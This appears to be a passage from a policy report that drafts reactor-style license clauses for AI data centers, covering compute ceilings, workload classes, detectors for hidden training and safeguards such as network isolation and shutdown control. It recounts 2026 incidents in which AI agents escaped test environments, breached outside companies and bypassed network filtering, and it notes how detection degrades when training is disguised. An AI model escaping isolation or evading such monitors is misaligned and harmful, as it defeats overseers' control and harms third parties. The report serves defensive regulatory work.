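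The clause gives a number and the halt setting allows for error, so the clause passes the second test if the operator can show that the counter is accurate to within 10%. Repeated trials with a job of known size could show that the hardware meets this standard, but they would not reveal operations that the software had assigned to the wrong model.

The third test is whether a particular person can decide, at a given moment, if the facility complies. A shift supervisor can read a counter and compare it with 9.1 × 10²⁵. The supervisor can't know what happened to the weights before they arrived, so they have to rely on the signed record from the previous site. If that record is wrong, the supervisor may run an illegal job in good faith.

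The clause does best on the fourth test because it gives each failure an action and a deadline. The deadline in Condition A can run from the time stamp on the counter, which is stricter than for a reactor, where the deadline usually runs from when a licensed operator decides that something is wrong.

The fifth test, whether someone else would reach the same answer, depends mostly on access. An inspector can repeat the hardware calculation from the chip logs, and the other calculation from the model's design and the number of training tokens. If the two results differ by more than recomputation can explain, at least one is wrong. Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors see the training code, the data and a FLOP estimate before any run above 10²² FLOP begins. That would help with item 6, since an inspector who has seen the data can ask where it came from. The clause also covers computation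 at undeclared facilities, but these measures would not help there because the inspector never sees it.

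## Writing a list of permitted workload classes

A license can also limit what the accelerators do, for instance by letting a company serve existing models but not train new ones. That requires workload classes, or categories of computing job, with boundaries that an operator and an inspector can both check. The closest reactor counterpart is the operating mode, which the operator can determine from quantities such as coolant temperature.

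### A mode table for a computing facility

A reactor is in one mode at a time, but a data center often does several kinds of work at once. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a facility where training and inference share one pool of accelerators. Customers' requests have priority, and training jobs use the remaining capacity. The same accelerator could serve customers at noon and train a model at midnight, so a compute license should assign a mode to each job rather than to the site.

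The 10²³ FLOP figure in this first draft of a mode table is a placeholder, taken from the limit on post-training that Scher and colleagues proposed.

| Mode | Title | Boundary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large training | The job updates a model's weights or generates data for training it, and the model has gained more than 10²³ FLOP since the regulator last accepted tests of it | Compute counter |
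| 2 | Fine-tuning and small training | The same activities, at or below 10²³ FLOP | Compute counter |
| 3 | Inference | The job runs a registered model, its weights do not change, and no training job receives its outputs | Weight fingerprints and network logs |
| 4 | Non-AI computing | The job runs a registered program that loads no model weights | Program fingerprint |
| 5 | Idle | The accelerators have no job and draw less than a stated power | Job scheduler and power meter |

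As at a reactor, higher mode numbers mean less activity. A fingerprint here is a cryptographic hash, a short number that software calculates from a file and that changes if anything in the file changes. For a model that the regulator has never accepted, the count in Modes 1 and 2 starts at zero when training begins.

The table needs two rules to cover every job. A job that fits more than one mode belongs to the one with the lowest number, and a job that fits none belongs to Mode 1. The second rule serves the same purpose as LCO 3.0.3, the reactor's default shutdown rule, which covers cases the drafters didn't foresee. Where a safeguard protects the whole building, the strictest mode of any job inside should apply.

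The boundary between Modes 1 and 2 applies to the total compute of successive jobs on the same model, unlike the post-training limit it is borrowed from. A second fine-tuning job of 9 × 10²² FLOP would therefore take a model into Mode 1.

Some other possible boundaries are too unreliable to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that number formats probably can't separate training from inference. Developers already train some large models in 8-bit formats, although people sometimes assume that training needs higher precision. Watching for changes to the weights in memory is more promising, but the report estimates that a working method could take up to three years to develop. Until one exists, the evidence for Mode 3 is mostly fingerprints of stored files, which don't show what happens to the copy in memory.

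Power use differs between classes too. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a steady load near the equipment's rated power for days or months, and inference as a load that rises and falls with demand. A study cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that training left about 3% of the power capacity unused and inference about 21%. But a busy inference server can also draw a lot of power at its peaks, so a license shouldn't define a class by power use, though a monitor can use it as a clue.

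### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

Scher and colleagues use both kinds of list. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they propose an "AI Technique Whitelist" maintained by the agreement's technical body. A run may use only techniques on the list. Techniques include model architectures, optimizers (the procedures for adjusting weights), ways of selecting data, and ways of dividing a run among chips. Prompting doesn't count as a technique because it doesn't change the model's weights. US and Chinese inspectors at the facility must check the code against the list and approve the run in writing before it starts. The technical body also approves in advance small changes that the developer may make during the run.

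The draft's forbidden list restricts research, including improvements to training that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" and methods for training across many sites outside monitored facilities. A permanent division would decide what counts as significant, interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and move the boundaries as conditions change.

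If a developer invents a better optimizer, an allowed list makes it unlawful in a monitored run until the technical body adds it, while a forbidden list permits it until someone decides it falls into a restricted category. Another reason Scher and colleagues give for the allowed list is that an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

An allowed list also delays harmless work. A new technique for making models safer would have to wait for approval like any other, and either the United States or China could veto adding it. Scher and colleagues let the technical body make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions would reduce the delay but require more decisions.

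A compute license should list allowed workload classes but probably not allowed techniques. Developers change techniques often, and an inspector has to read code to identify them. The classes in the mode table depend on whether weights change and where outputs go, so five entries are enough. A list of allowed classes also matches reactor limits, which cover the plant states that engineers have analyzed. A list of forbidden workloads would be justified only if analysts had found every other workload acceptably safe.

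A regulator could support the list with physical limits. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could restrict a cluster to inference. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals from eight works, of which five include limits on bandwidth or delay between chips and four require an authority's approval before training. In a license, slow cables would be a design feature. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, Scher and colleagues would require the operator to switch the chips off.

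### Why reinforcement learning blurs the boundary

In reinforcement learning, a rollout is one attempt by the model at a task. The current model generates several rollouts for each task in a batch, and after each update the new weights go back to the machines that generate the next batch of rollouts. With 500 tasks and 16 rollouts per task, the model produces 8,000 answers before each update.

Generating those answers is inference, and it can take most of the training time. In the runs measured in *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when answers were limited to about 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. The share varies with the task. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier figures of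 roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%, but measured only 49% and 58% in their own smaller tests, where answers were shorter. An inspector who looked at a run with long answers at a random moment would usually see inference.

Generation's share of operations can be very different from its share of time. By the usual approximation, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes about 6. If the developer uses each generated token once, generation accounts for 2/(2 + 6), or a quarter, of the operations, even when it takes nine-tenths of the time. Generation is slow because the chips spend much of it waiting for data from memory. A rule based on time would therefore classify the run as inference, while one based on operations would classify it as training.

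Looking at the machines doesn't settle how to classify a workload either. Gholipour and colleagues point out that developers generate rollouts with the same software they use to serve customers. Generating rollouts differs from serving customers in that the slowest answers can hold up the next update, and the probabilities recorded for each token have to agree with those the training software calculates. New weights also keep arriving as training proceeds, which would be unusual for a model in ordinary service.

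Developers can also generate rollouts and update the weights on separate machines, and *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems that do both in parallel this way. If the two groups of machines were in different buildings, an inspector at the one generating rollouts would find only inference. Slow cables between the chips there might not prevent them from generating rollouts. The license should therefore treat machines that generate rollouts as part of the training job they supply. This is why Mode 3 requires both that the weights stay the same and that no training job receives the outputs.

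Inference can also make a model more capable without any training. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that developers can get better results by sampling many answers or letting the model reason for longer, sometimes with as much computation as a small training run. A ceiling on training compute doesn't cover this work. If a safety analysis found it dangerous, Mode 3 would need its own limit, perhaps on how many accelerators may work on one task. That limit could be difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous.

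### How well instruments can tell the classes apart

An inspector needs a way to check what an operator declares. In April, Ansari (2026) reported in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs when users cooperated. A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new ones. Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Three studies since then have measured the accuracy of different instruments.

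Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters already built into Nvidia's chips to detect whether a chip was training a model. Software read nine counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second, and a classifier used 30 seconds of readings to label the chip's work as training or not. The researchers ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times on 9 GPU models (GPUs are the most common type of accelerator). Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation and video rendering.

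The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads. On ordinary workloads run on a GPU model it had not learned from, it was at least 99.4% accurate. These results have a physical basis, since training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on them. The counters do not reveal the model's weights or data, which should make companies more willing to accept the method. But the results hold only if the operator can't alter the readings, and the largest tests used 8 GPUs on one machine.

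Inspectors who use their own instruments do not have to rely on the operator's readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled it 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary workloads, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing, counting an idle chip as one kind. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not learned from. Because more than half of the recordings were of training, they also calculated the macro-averaged F1, a score that gives each class equal weight and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The classifier scored 0.955 out of a maximum of 1.

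The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, a step absent from inference in which the chip writes new values for the weights. Memory speed probably limits this step more than arithmetic does, so the chip draws less power and the current has a distinct pattern. Every five-second recording of training contained at least one complete update, but an inspector might have to watch a slower job for longer. The study used a single chip, and the method requires access to the inside of the server.

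*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether training can be detected from one meter on a facility's power supply. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, so the facility's power draw rises and falls about once a second. The detector looks for this rhythm in five minutes of readings. It found at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms on 1% of recordings without a large run, and needed only two meter readings a second.

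All the power data in that study were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the training simulation on published measurements, but they built the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. The detector also responds to the rhythm rather than to training itself, so running a large batch of test questions through a finished model could set it off. If a facility is permitted to fine-tune models, the meter can't show whether a rhythm comes from the permitted job or how large the job is.

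None of the three instruments can locate the boundary between Modes 1 and 2. They detect signs of training, and a fine-tuning job shows many of the same signs as a large run. Locating that boundary requires the compute counter and its supporting records. In all three studies, detection became less reliable when someone deliberately disguised the training.

### What a flag proves

Suppose inspectors check 10,000 jobs that operators have declared as inference or non-AI computing, and 100 of them are really unauthorized training. Each check uses 30 seconds of readings, and the classifier performs as Rahman and Tajdari found.

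| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized training | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent jobs | 303 | 9,597 | 9,900 |
| Total | 402 | 9,598 | 10,000 |

Only 99 of the 402 flagged jobs, or about 25%, are unauthorized. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, about 97% of the flags were correct, but most of their runs were training. The classifier performs equally well in both cases, but the share of correct flags depends on how common training is among the jobs it checks.

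If *b* is the share of jobs that are unauthorized, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of innocent jobs that it flags, the chance that a flagged job is unauthorized is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When operators run fewer unauthorized jobs, a flagged job is less likely to be unauthorized. With 10 unauthorized jobs instead of 100, the chance falls to about 3%. For a flag to be right 95% of the time in the original example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.05% without any loss of detection.

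A flag can therefore justify an inspection but not a penalty. The classifier works well for choosing what to inspect. Inspectors who examined the 402 flagged jobs would find 99 of the 100 violations and could skip the other 9,598 jobs. Rahman and Tajdari note that the threshold for a flag is adjustable. A regulator that always inspects before it punishes can set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company that doesn't want to bother its customers would set it higher.

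The license must also define how long a check lasts. A day contains 2,880 periods of 30 seconds, so a monitor that classified each one separately would flag an innocent job about 88 times a day at the average rate. Combining the results over a longer period reduces false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues tested a method that accumulates evidence from five-minute readings, and it raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. At that rate, 9,900 innocent jobs would produce about 15 false alarms instead of 303.

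Longer observation removes random errors, but it doesn't help when a job that isn't training always looks like training. A company that runs bulk evaluations every day might set off the monitor every day, and a second instrument that responded to the same pattern would give the same false alarm. An inspector then has to look at the job's records.

The example leaves out permitted fine-tuning, which the classifier would flag too. The inspector should therefore compare the classifier's result with the job's declared mode. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is one early study of this narrower problem.

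### A draft clause

This clause uses the mode table and applies whenever the accelerators have power. The completion times are placeholders.

1. *Permitted classes.* The licensee may run jobs in Modes 2 to 5. Each job in Mode 1 requires the regulator's written approval.
2. *Job.* A training job includes all computation, at any site, that updates one model's weights or generates or scores data for those updates. An inference job includes all computation by which the licensee serves one model.
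3. *Declaration.* Before a job starts, the licensee shall record its mode, the accelerators it will use, the fingerprint of its model or program, and where its outputs will go.
4. *Overlaps and gaps.* A job that fits more than one mode belongs to the one with the lowest number. A job that fits none belongs to Mode 1.
5. *Monitoring results.* A classifier's result is a reason to verify a job's mode. It is not a violation by itself.

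| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| A. One day of monitoring results conflicts with a job's declared mode | A.1 Verify the mode from the job's records and send them to the inspector | 24 hours |
| B. The records do not confirm the declared mode, OR the operator has not completed A.1 in time | B.1 Stop the job and keep its weights and logs | 1 hour |
| C. A job runs in Mode 1 without approval | C.1 Stop the job | Immediately |
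| | AND C.2 Notify the regulator | 1 hour |

Condition B specifies what happens when a verification fails, so the operator can't use the rest of the 24 hours after finding that the declaration was wrong.

The draft does fairly well on the first test of precision, which is whether the clause limits a defined quantity. It defines a job, which the earlier draft on logging servers did not. The limit on outputs is less clear. Suppose a company serves customers for a year, stores the conversations, and then decides to train on them. No training job was receiving the outputs when the model produced them, so the work was properly in Mode 3. The license could address this by requiring the later training job to declare where its data came from.

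The second test requires a number and an instrument accurate enough to make that number meaningful. A 10% error in the compute counter affects only jobs close to 10²³ FLOP, and a fingerprint either matches or doesn't. The classifier's errors mainly change how many records people have to examine. They would matter much more if the clause treated a flag as a violation.

A shift supervisor can decide most cases by comparing the declaration with the scheduler and the fingerprints, as the third test requires. But if the outputs go to another company, the supervisor has to trust the customer's account of what happens to them. The signed compute records discussed along with the ceiling have a similar weakness.

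Every condition has an action and a deadline, so the draft passes the fourth test. The times may be too long for the largest clusters, though. The 100,000-accelerator cluster in the ceiling example does about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. In one day of monitoring and one day of checking records, it could add nearly 70 times the amount that separates Mode 2 from Mode 1. A shorter period would catch such a run earlier but produce more false alarms.

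For the fifth test, an inspector can recalculate the fingerprints, read the logs and use a probe that the operator doesn't control. These checks work only where inspectors have access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inference needs relatively few chips, so checks on chip use would give high confidence only if they covered virtually all the relevant clusters. An inspector could confirm every declaration at a licensed facility and still not know that an unlicensed site was generating rollouts for someone else's model.

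## Stating which safeguards must be working

The clauses on training compute and workload classes limit what the accelerators may do, but they don't stop a thief from copying a model's weights or a model under test from reaching the internet. A license has to require separate safeguards against both. It also has to define "working" so that a data-center supervisor can apply the definition to a firewall as readily as a reactor crew applies one to a pump.

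### What "operable" means

In the NRC's model technical specifications for Westinghouse plants, a system is operable when it can perform its specified safety function and everything it needs to do so, including instruments, controls, electrical power, cooling water and lubrication, can also function. Most safety equipment sits idle until an accident, so the test is whether it could do the job. An undamaged emergency pump without cooling water may start, but it would soon overheat, so it is inoperable.

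The words "specified safety function" tie the definition to the accident analysis. If the analysis assumes a certain flow of water and a pump can deliver only 80% of it, the pump is inoperable even though it runs. Similarly, monitoring software that covers half the jobs in a data center would be inoperable if the safety case assumes it covers all of them.

Some reactor owners had apparently misunderstood the term "operable", and the NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980) asked all owners to propose an explicit definition for their licenses within 30 days. The letter ties operability to the single-failure criterion from the two-pump example. LCOs require every redundant component to be operable, so that one failure doesn't remove the function. The NRC described the time allowed for repairing a redundant component as a temporary relaxation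 of the criterion.

An LCO's table also leaves out failures of support systems, because there are too many combinations to list. Ten pieces of equipment, each working or broken, have 1,024 possible combined states. The NRC covers these failures with the definition of "operable" and the default shutdown rule.

### When a support system fails

Read literally, the 1980 definition could make one failure count as dozens. The letter's example is a plant with two emergency diesel generators, where the crew has 72 hours to repair one that fails. Everything that generator would power in an emergency is also inoperable under the definition, and each item has its own required action and deadline. The NRC let the crew follow only the generator's deadline, provided that the normal power supply and all the redundant equipment on the other side of the plant worked.

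Suppose generator A is out of service and pump B, on the other side, is broken. If the plant lost outside power, pump A would have no electricity, so neither pump could run. Either failure is tolerable alone, but the 1980 rule required a shutdown when both occurred together. The current model keeps this check. If the matching equipment on the other side is inoperable, the crew has four hours to declare the equipment that depends on the failed generator inoperable too.

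LCO 3.0.6 treats other support systems similarly. The crew follows only the support system's actions, but must also evaluate whether the plant has lost a safety function. If it has, the crew must follow the actions for that loss.

The 1980 letter also asked plants to check their logs promptly after discovering that something is inoperable and before taking anything out of service. Similarly, an administrator about to update one firewall should have to check the logs for the other first.

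### Four candidate safeguards

The table applies the definition to the safeguards that a compute license would most likely require. The tests are suggestions.

| Safeguard | Function | Support systems | Pass or fail test | Two independent versions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Block connections to anything outside an approved list | Firewall settings, administrator accounts, and every shared service that jobs can reach | Test connections from inside a job to unapproved addresses all fail | Yes, one around the job and one around the cluster |
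| Activity monitoring | Record what jobs do and alert a person to listed events | Sensors, log storage, alert software and staff on call | A harmless test event produces an alert that a named person acknowledges in time | Partly, since two monitors can miss the same behavior |
| Weight security | Prevent unauthorized copying of weights | Encryption keys, access permissions and a list of all copies | Every copy is in approved storage, and an account without permission can't open it | Partly, since a running model needs its weights in usable form |
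| Shutdown control | Stop one job, or all of them, on command | A list of running jobs, a command network and staff with authority to act | A test job stops within a stated time, and a power meter confirms it | Yes, a software command and a power switch |

Some of these tests can be modeled on reactor tests. In the NRC's channel operational test, technicians inject a signal as close to the sensor as practicable and check that every device in the channel responds. A planted test event can similarly check the whole activity-monitoring chain, including the person at the end of it. For emergency equipment, engineers measure the time from when a variable passes its setpoint until the equipment can do its job. A test of the shutdown control should likewise run until the accelerators stop, since the software may acknowledge a command well before then.

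Two versions of a safeguard protect much less if they depend on the same support system. Suppose each of two isolation layers is out of order 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are out at once about 0.01% of the time. If one failure in ten comes from something the layers share, such as an administrator account, both are out about 0.11% of the time, roughly 11 times as often.

That arithmetic assumes random failures. Firewalls differ most from pumps in this respect, because a capable AI system may search for a firewall's weaknesses, while nothing in a reactor searches for a pump's. A barrier that passes every scheduled test can still have an unknown flaw, so for such safeguards "operable" can only mean that the safeguard passes its tests and has no known, unrepaired flaw. The main protection against unknown flaws is a second barrier of a different design.

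### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Three sets of incidents in 2026 show how these definitions would have worked. In July, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped from isolated test environments during cybersecurity evaluations, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the test environments had no direct internet access but could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. This service was the weak point; in reactor terms, a support system for the isolation had failed.

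| Date in 2026 | What happened | Could OpenAI have declared the isolation inoperable? |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access | Yes, because the function had failed |
| June 27 | Staff traced a security alert to an evaluation whose agents were misusing the package service | Yes, because a support system was not doing its part |
| July 5 | Responders found that the service was compromised and took it offline | Yes, and taking it offline had much the same effect |
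| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the evaluations after making repairs | Only if testing had found the remaining flaw |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | Only once someone noticed |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led OpenAI to discover the intrusion and begin containing it | Yes, six days after the intrusion had ended |

An operability rule would therefore have applied 46 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began on July 11. The May episode involved other workloads, but they also depended on the package service. On June 27 the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

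The July 7 restart is a harder case because the agents then used a separate, previously unknown flaw, so the safeguards might well have passed a scheduled test that morning. A requirement for two independent layers would have had a better chance of preventing the escape, provided that the package service could not open a way through both. OpenAI now plans two such layers of controls for high-risk work, one at the test environment and another at the cluster. Its report also calls for multiple independent controls for each security objective.

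The incident tested two other safeguards. Activity monitoring produced alerts in June and July, but none led OpenAI to discover the renewed escape between July 8 and July 19. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI has since expanded software that reads a model's written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

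The shutdown control relied on an incomplete inventory of what was running. By July 23 staff had reported that every workload using the model family behind most of the attack was shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. Six days later it found and stopped another version from the same family. Testing whether staff could stop every job using a given model might have exposed the gap earlier. In August OpenAI was still developing company-wide tools to halt evaluations by type.

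Outside reviewers have not settled whether someone should have acted in May or June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to examine only July 7 to 13.

### Anthropic's evaluations and the September failure

Anthropic's case is simpler because the isolation was missing from the start. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from or through a third party's test environment and entered the systems of three organizations. Anthropic blamed a "configuration error", according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

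The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic began looking only on July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic had found all three incidents by the next day. The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*). A test connection from inside the environment before the evaluation began would probably have revealed the open access in minutes, and anyone who saw the result could have declared the isolation inoperable.

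A license should also cover environments that, like this one, belong to someone other than the licensee. If the duty covers only equipment that the licensee owns, the licensee can lose a safeguard by hiring a contractor. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and a license should require the same of licensees.

The third case happened on September 20, less than a month after OpenAI published its plan for two layers. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. A clause limited to evaluations would not have covered this training run. If the filter was the only barrier, a two-layer rule would have made the run unlawful before it started. If there were two layers, staff could have declared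 one inoperable beforehand only if they knew of the flaw or had found it in a test.

### Tests that need safeguards switched off

The models that attacked Hugging Face were "operating under reduced safeguards", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had left out the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure everything the models could do. That is a legitimate reason, since a company that tests only a restrained model may underestimate what someone who stole it could do with it.

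Reactor operators face a similar problem because measuring the basic nuclear properties of a core sometimes requires putting control rods in positions that the LCOs forbid. LCO 3.0.7 permits this through test exceptions, which relax named requirements and leave the rest in force.

LCO 3.1.8 allows a narrow exception for physics tests begun in Mode 2. The crew may suspend five LCOs, including those on rod alignment and rod insertion, and may run four instrument functions with three channels each. During the tests, reactor power must stay below 5%, the coolant must stay at or above about 531 °F, and the shutdown margin must remain within its limits. The crew tests certain power instruments before starting, then checks power and temperature every 30 minutes. If power exceeds its limit, the crew must immediately open the reactor trip breakers, which drops the rods. If the shutdown margin is too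 small, the crew must begin adding boron within 15 minutes and stop using the exception within an hour.

The exception thus replaces some protections with others. Below 5% power, the core holds less energy that could cause damage, and the frequent checks catch problems early. OpenAI's evaluations removed protections inside the model and its software, so safety depended mostly on the isolation outside. The company later found that using its normal ChatGPT software and instructions can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these evaluations by a factor of more than 100. If an exception allows a protection that strong to be removed, the drafter should ask what will replace it.

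Evaluations with some safeguards switched off need the same kind of exception. It should name the safeguards that staff may switch off and require the others to pass a test just before the evaluation begins. Like the 5% power limit, a limit on the number of agents running at once could reduce how much can happen before someone intervenes. The time normally allowed for repairing a failed isolation layer shouldn't apply during the evaluation, because the single-failure criterion matters most when other protections are off.

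The main objection is that this would make safety testing slower and more expensive, so companies might do less of it. A license can reduce that risk by requiring the tests as well as setting terms for them. Some tests also need internet access. Those should need separate approval, because this exception relies on isolation as its safeguard.

### Specific rules or broad principles

These proposals assume that a regulator should write detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares rules with broad principles such as "AI systems should be safe and secure". Rules give companies more certainty about what is required and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date, whereas principles adapt better.

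To decide how specific a requirement should be, a regulator can ask how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behavior would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether companies' incentives match the public interest. To decide who should write the details, it can ask which body has the expertise, how often the text will need updating, and whether a higher authority can supervise the work. Expertise is a problem for AI regulation because most of it is inside the companies.

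They apply these questions to nine safety practices from a UK government paper. They would make reporting duties quite specific, since governments know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. Requirements for security controls, including those for model weights, would be moderately specific, because the measures are complex and depend on the details of each system, but national security experts know a great deal about protecting secrets. They would keep requirements on preventing and monitoring misuse abstract because the techniques will change. These requirements include being ready to withdraw a model quickly, which is close to a shutdown control.

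They recommend starting mostly with principles under close supervision and adding rules over time. They point out that the NRC moved toward principles from the 1990s, after detailed requirements had proved burdensome without preventing major accidents such as Three Mile Island. That is a good reason not to copy reactor regulation wholesale. But the NRC's 2021 model still states its limits in rod steps, degrees and minutes, so principles elsewhere in the system have not replaced exact rules in the license.

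The 2026 incidents strengthen the case for writing some of the rules now. Schuett and colleagues wrote before the incidents, and their questions now point more clearly to a rule for network isolation. Companies have described the failures, and the remedies, such as blocking connections by default and testing the block, are ordinary security practice. A company waiting for evaluation results also has a reason to restart too soon.

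Shutdown control is also ready for a rule, because a job either stops in time or doesn't. For activity monitoring, a regulator can set rules for which jobs the monitor must cover and how quickly a person must respond, but should leave the methods of detecting suspicious behavior to a principle with expert review. A rule can also cover the list of weight copies and access permissions. Experts should judge whether the weights' protection could withstand a skilled foreign intelligence service. They should also judge the model's own good behavior, which has no reliable pass or fail test.

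An operator could still reduce testing to box-ticking, running a connection test every morning but ignoring an alert like the one on June 27. The NRC model addresses this by treating a failure between scheduled tests the same as a failure during one.

### A draft clause

Network isolation is the best candidate for a first LCO. The times and the number of agents below are placeholders.

1. *Limit.* The licensee shall keep two layers of network isolation operable. Each layer shall be able, by itself, to block every connection outside the approved list.
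2. *Operable.* A layer is operable if it passed its latest connection test, its settings match the approved version, and no known way around it remains unrepaired. This includes ways through any service that jobs can reach.
3. *Independence.* The layers shall not share an administrator account, or any service whose failure could open both.
4. *Applicability.* The clause applies whenever a model that can use software tools is in training or under evaluation, at the licensee's site or a contractor's.
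5. *Evidence of escape.* If a job appears to have reached an unapproved system, both layers are inoperable until the shift supervisor records proof that the report is false, or the licensee repairs the cause and tests both layers.
6. *Test exception.* The licensee may switch off the misuse safeguards named in an approved test plan. During the test, both isolation layers, activity monitoring and the shutdown control shall be operable, and no more than 100 agents may run at once. Each of these safeguards shall have passed a test in the 24 hours before the start.

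| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| A. One layer inoperable | A.1 Test the other layer | 1 hour |
| | AND A.2 Restore the inoperable layer | 24 hours |
| B. Any requirement of item 6 not met during a test under that item | B.1 Stop the test | Immediately |
| C. Both layers inoperable, OR the operator has not completed A.1 or A.2 in time | C.1 Stop every job that the clause covers | Immediately |

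On May 26, evidence of forbidden internet access would have put OpenAI in Condition C. On June 27, misuse of the package service would have made at least one layer inoperable, and Condition B would have ended the evaluation regardless of what the on-call staff advised. Anthropic's evaluations could not have started, because the contractor's environment, which item 4 covers, would have failed a connection test. The clause could not have revealed the unknown flaw behind the July 8 escape, but it would have kept a second layer in place.

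Item 3 is the hardest to enforce. A supervisor can read a test result, but two competent engineers might disagree about whether a given service could open both layers. The licensee could submit a diagram of every service each layer depends on, and the regulator could approve it before operation begins. An inspector would then check the facility against the diagram instead of judging independence on the spot. But engineers change data-center software constantly, so the diagram would stay accurate only if each change required updating it.

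Item 5 also has a drawback. If false alarms are common, the clause will stop harmless work until someone can show that nothing escaped. A regulator could narrow the evidence that counts, for example to a logged connection or a report from an outside organization. But a narrower list makes it more likely that staff will again see a warning and decide that the evaluation can continue.

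## Setting the required actions and the time allowed

An operator who finds a broken safeguard needs to know how long the machines may keep running. The completion times in the clauses drafted so far are placeholders. Reactor engineers also started with rough figures, and they needed decades before they could calculate better ones.

### Times based on judgment

Section 50.36 requires an operator to shut down or take remedial action but sets no deadlines, as the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) notes in *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (2006). The NRC added deadlines when it licensed each plant or later amended its license. An NRC task group acknowledged that outage times came from "engineering judgment" and not from estimates of how likely an accident was. The group thought such estimates could help, but that judgment should remain the main basis for changes.

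A time limit set by judgment can't reflect what else is broken. If a license allows seven days to repair a pump, the crew has seven days whether every other safety system is in perfect order or several are barely within their own limits.

For decades, reactors ran under time limits set by judgment, so an AI regulator can set deadlines before it has a risk model. It should say openly that these deadlines are judgments, because operators will otherwise assume they were calculated.

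### Calculating the time from risk

In 2007 the NRC approved NEI 06-09, a method from the Nuclear Energy Institute (the US nuclear industry's trade association) for calculating a completion time from the actual state of the plant. The plant's engineers use their probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how much an outage raises the yearly rate of core damage. Then

time allowed = permitted added risk ÷ increase in risk rate

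The outage may add at most a 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) chance of core damage. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving plants that want to use the method, confirms this limit and gives another of 10⁻⁶ for a large early release of radioactivity. The crew has to stay within both. The original completion time stays in the license as the "front stop". The maximum, called the "back stop", is 30 days, however low the calculated risk.

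Here are two outages, each with an original limit of seven days. The release limit is assumed not to matter in either.

| | First outage | Second outage |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in core-damage rate | 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year | 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year |
| 10⁻⁵ ÷ increase | 0.02 years, or 7.3 days | 0.2 years, or 73 days |
| Time allowed | 7.3 days | 30 days |
| Added risk reaches 10⁻⁶ after | 17.5 hours | 7.3 days |

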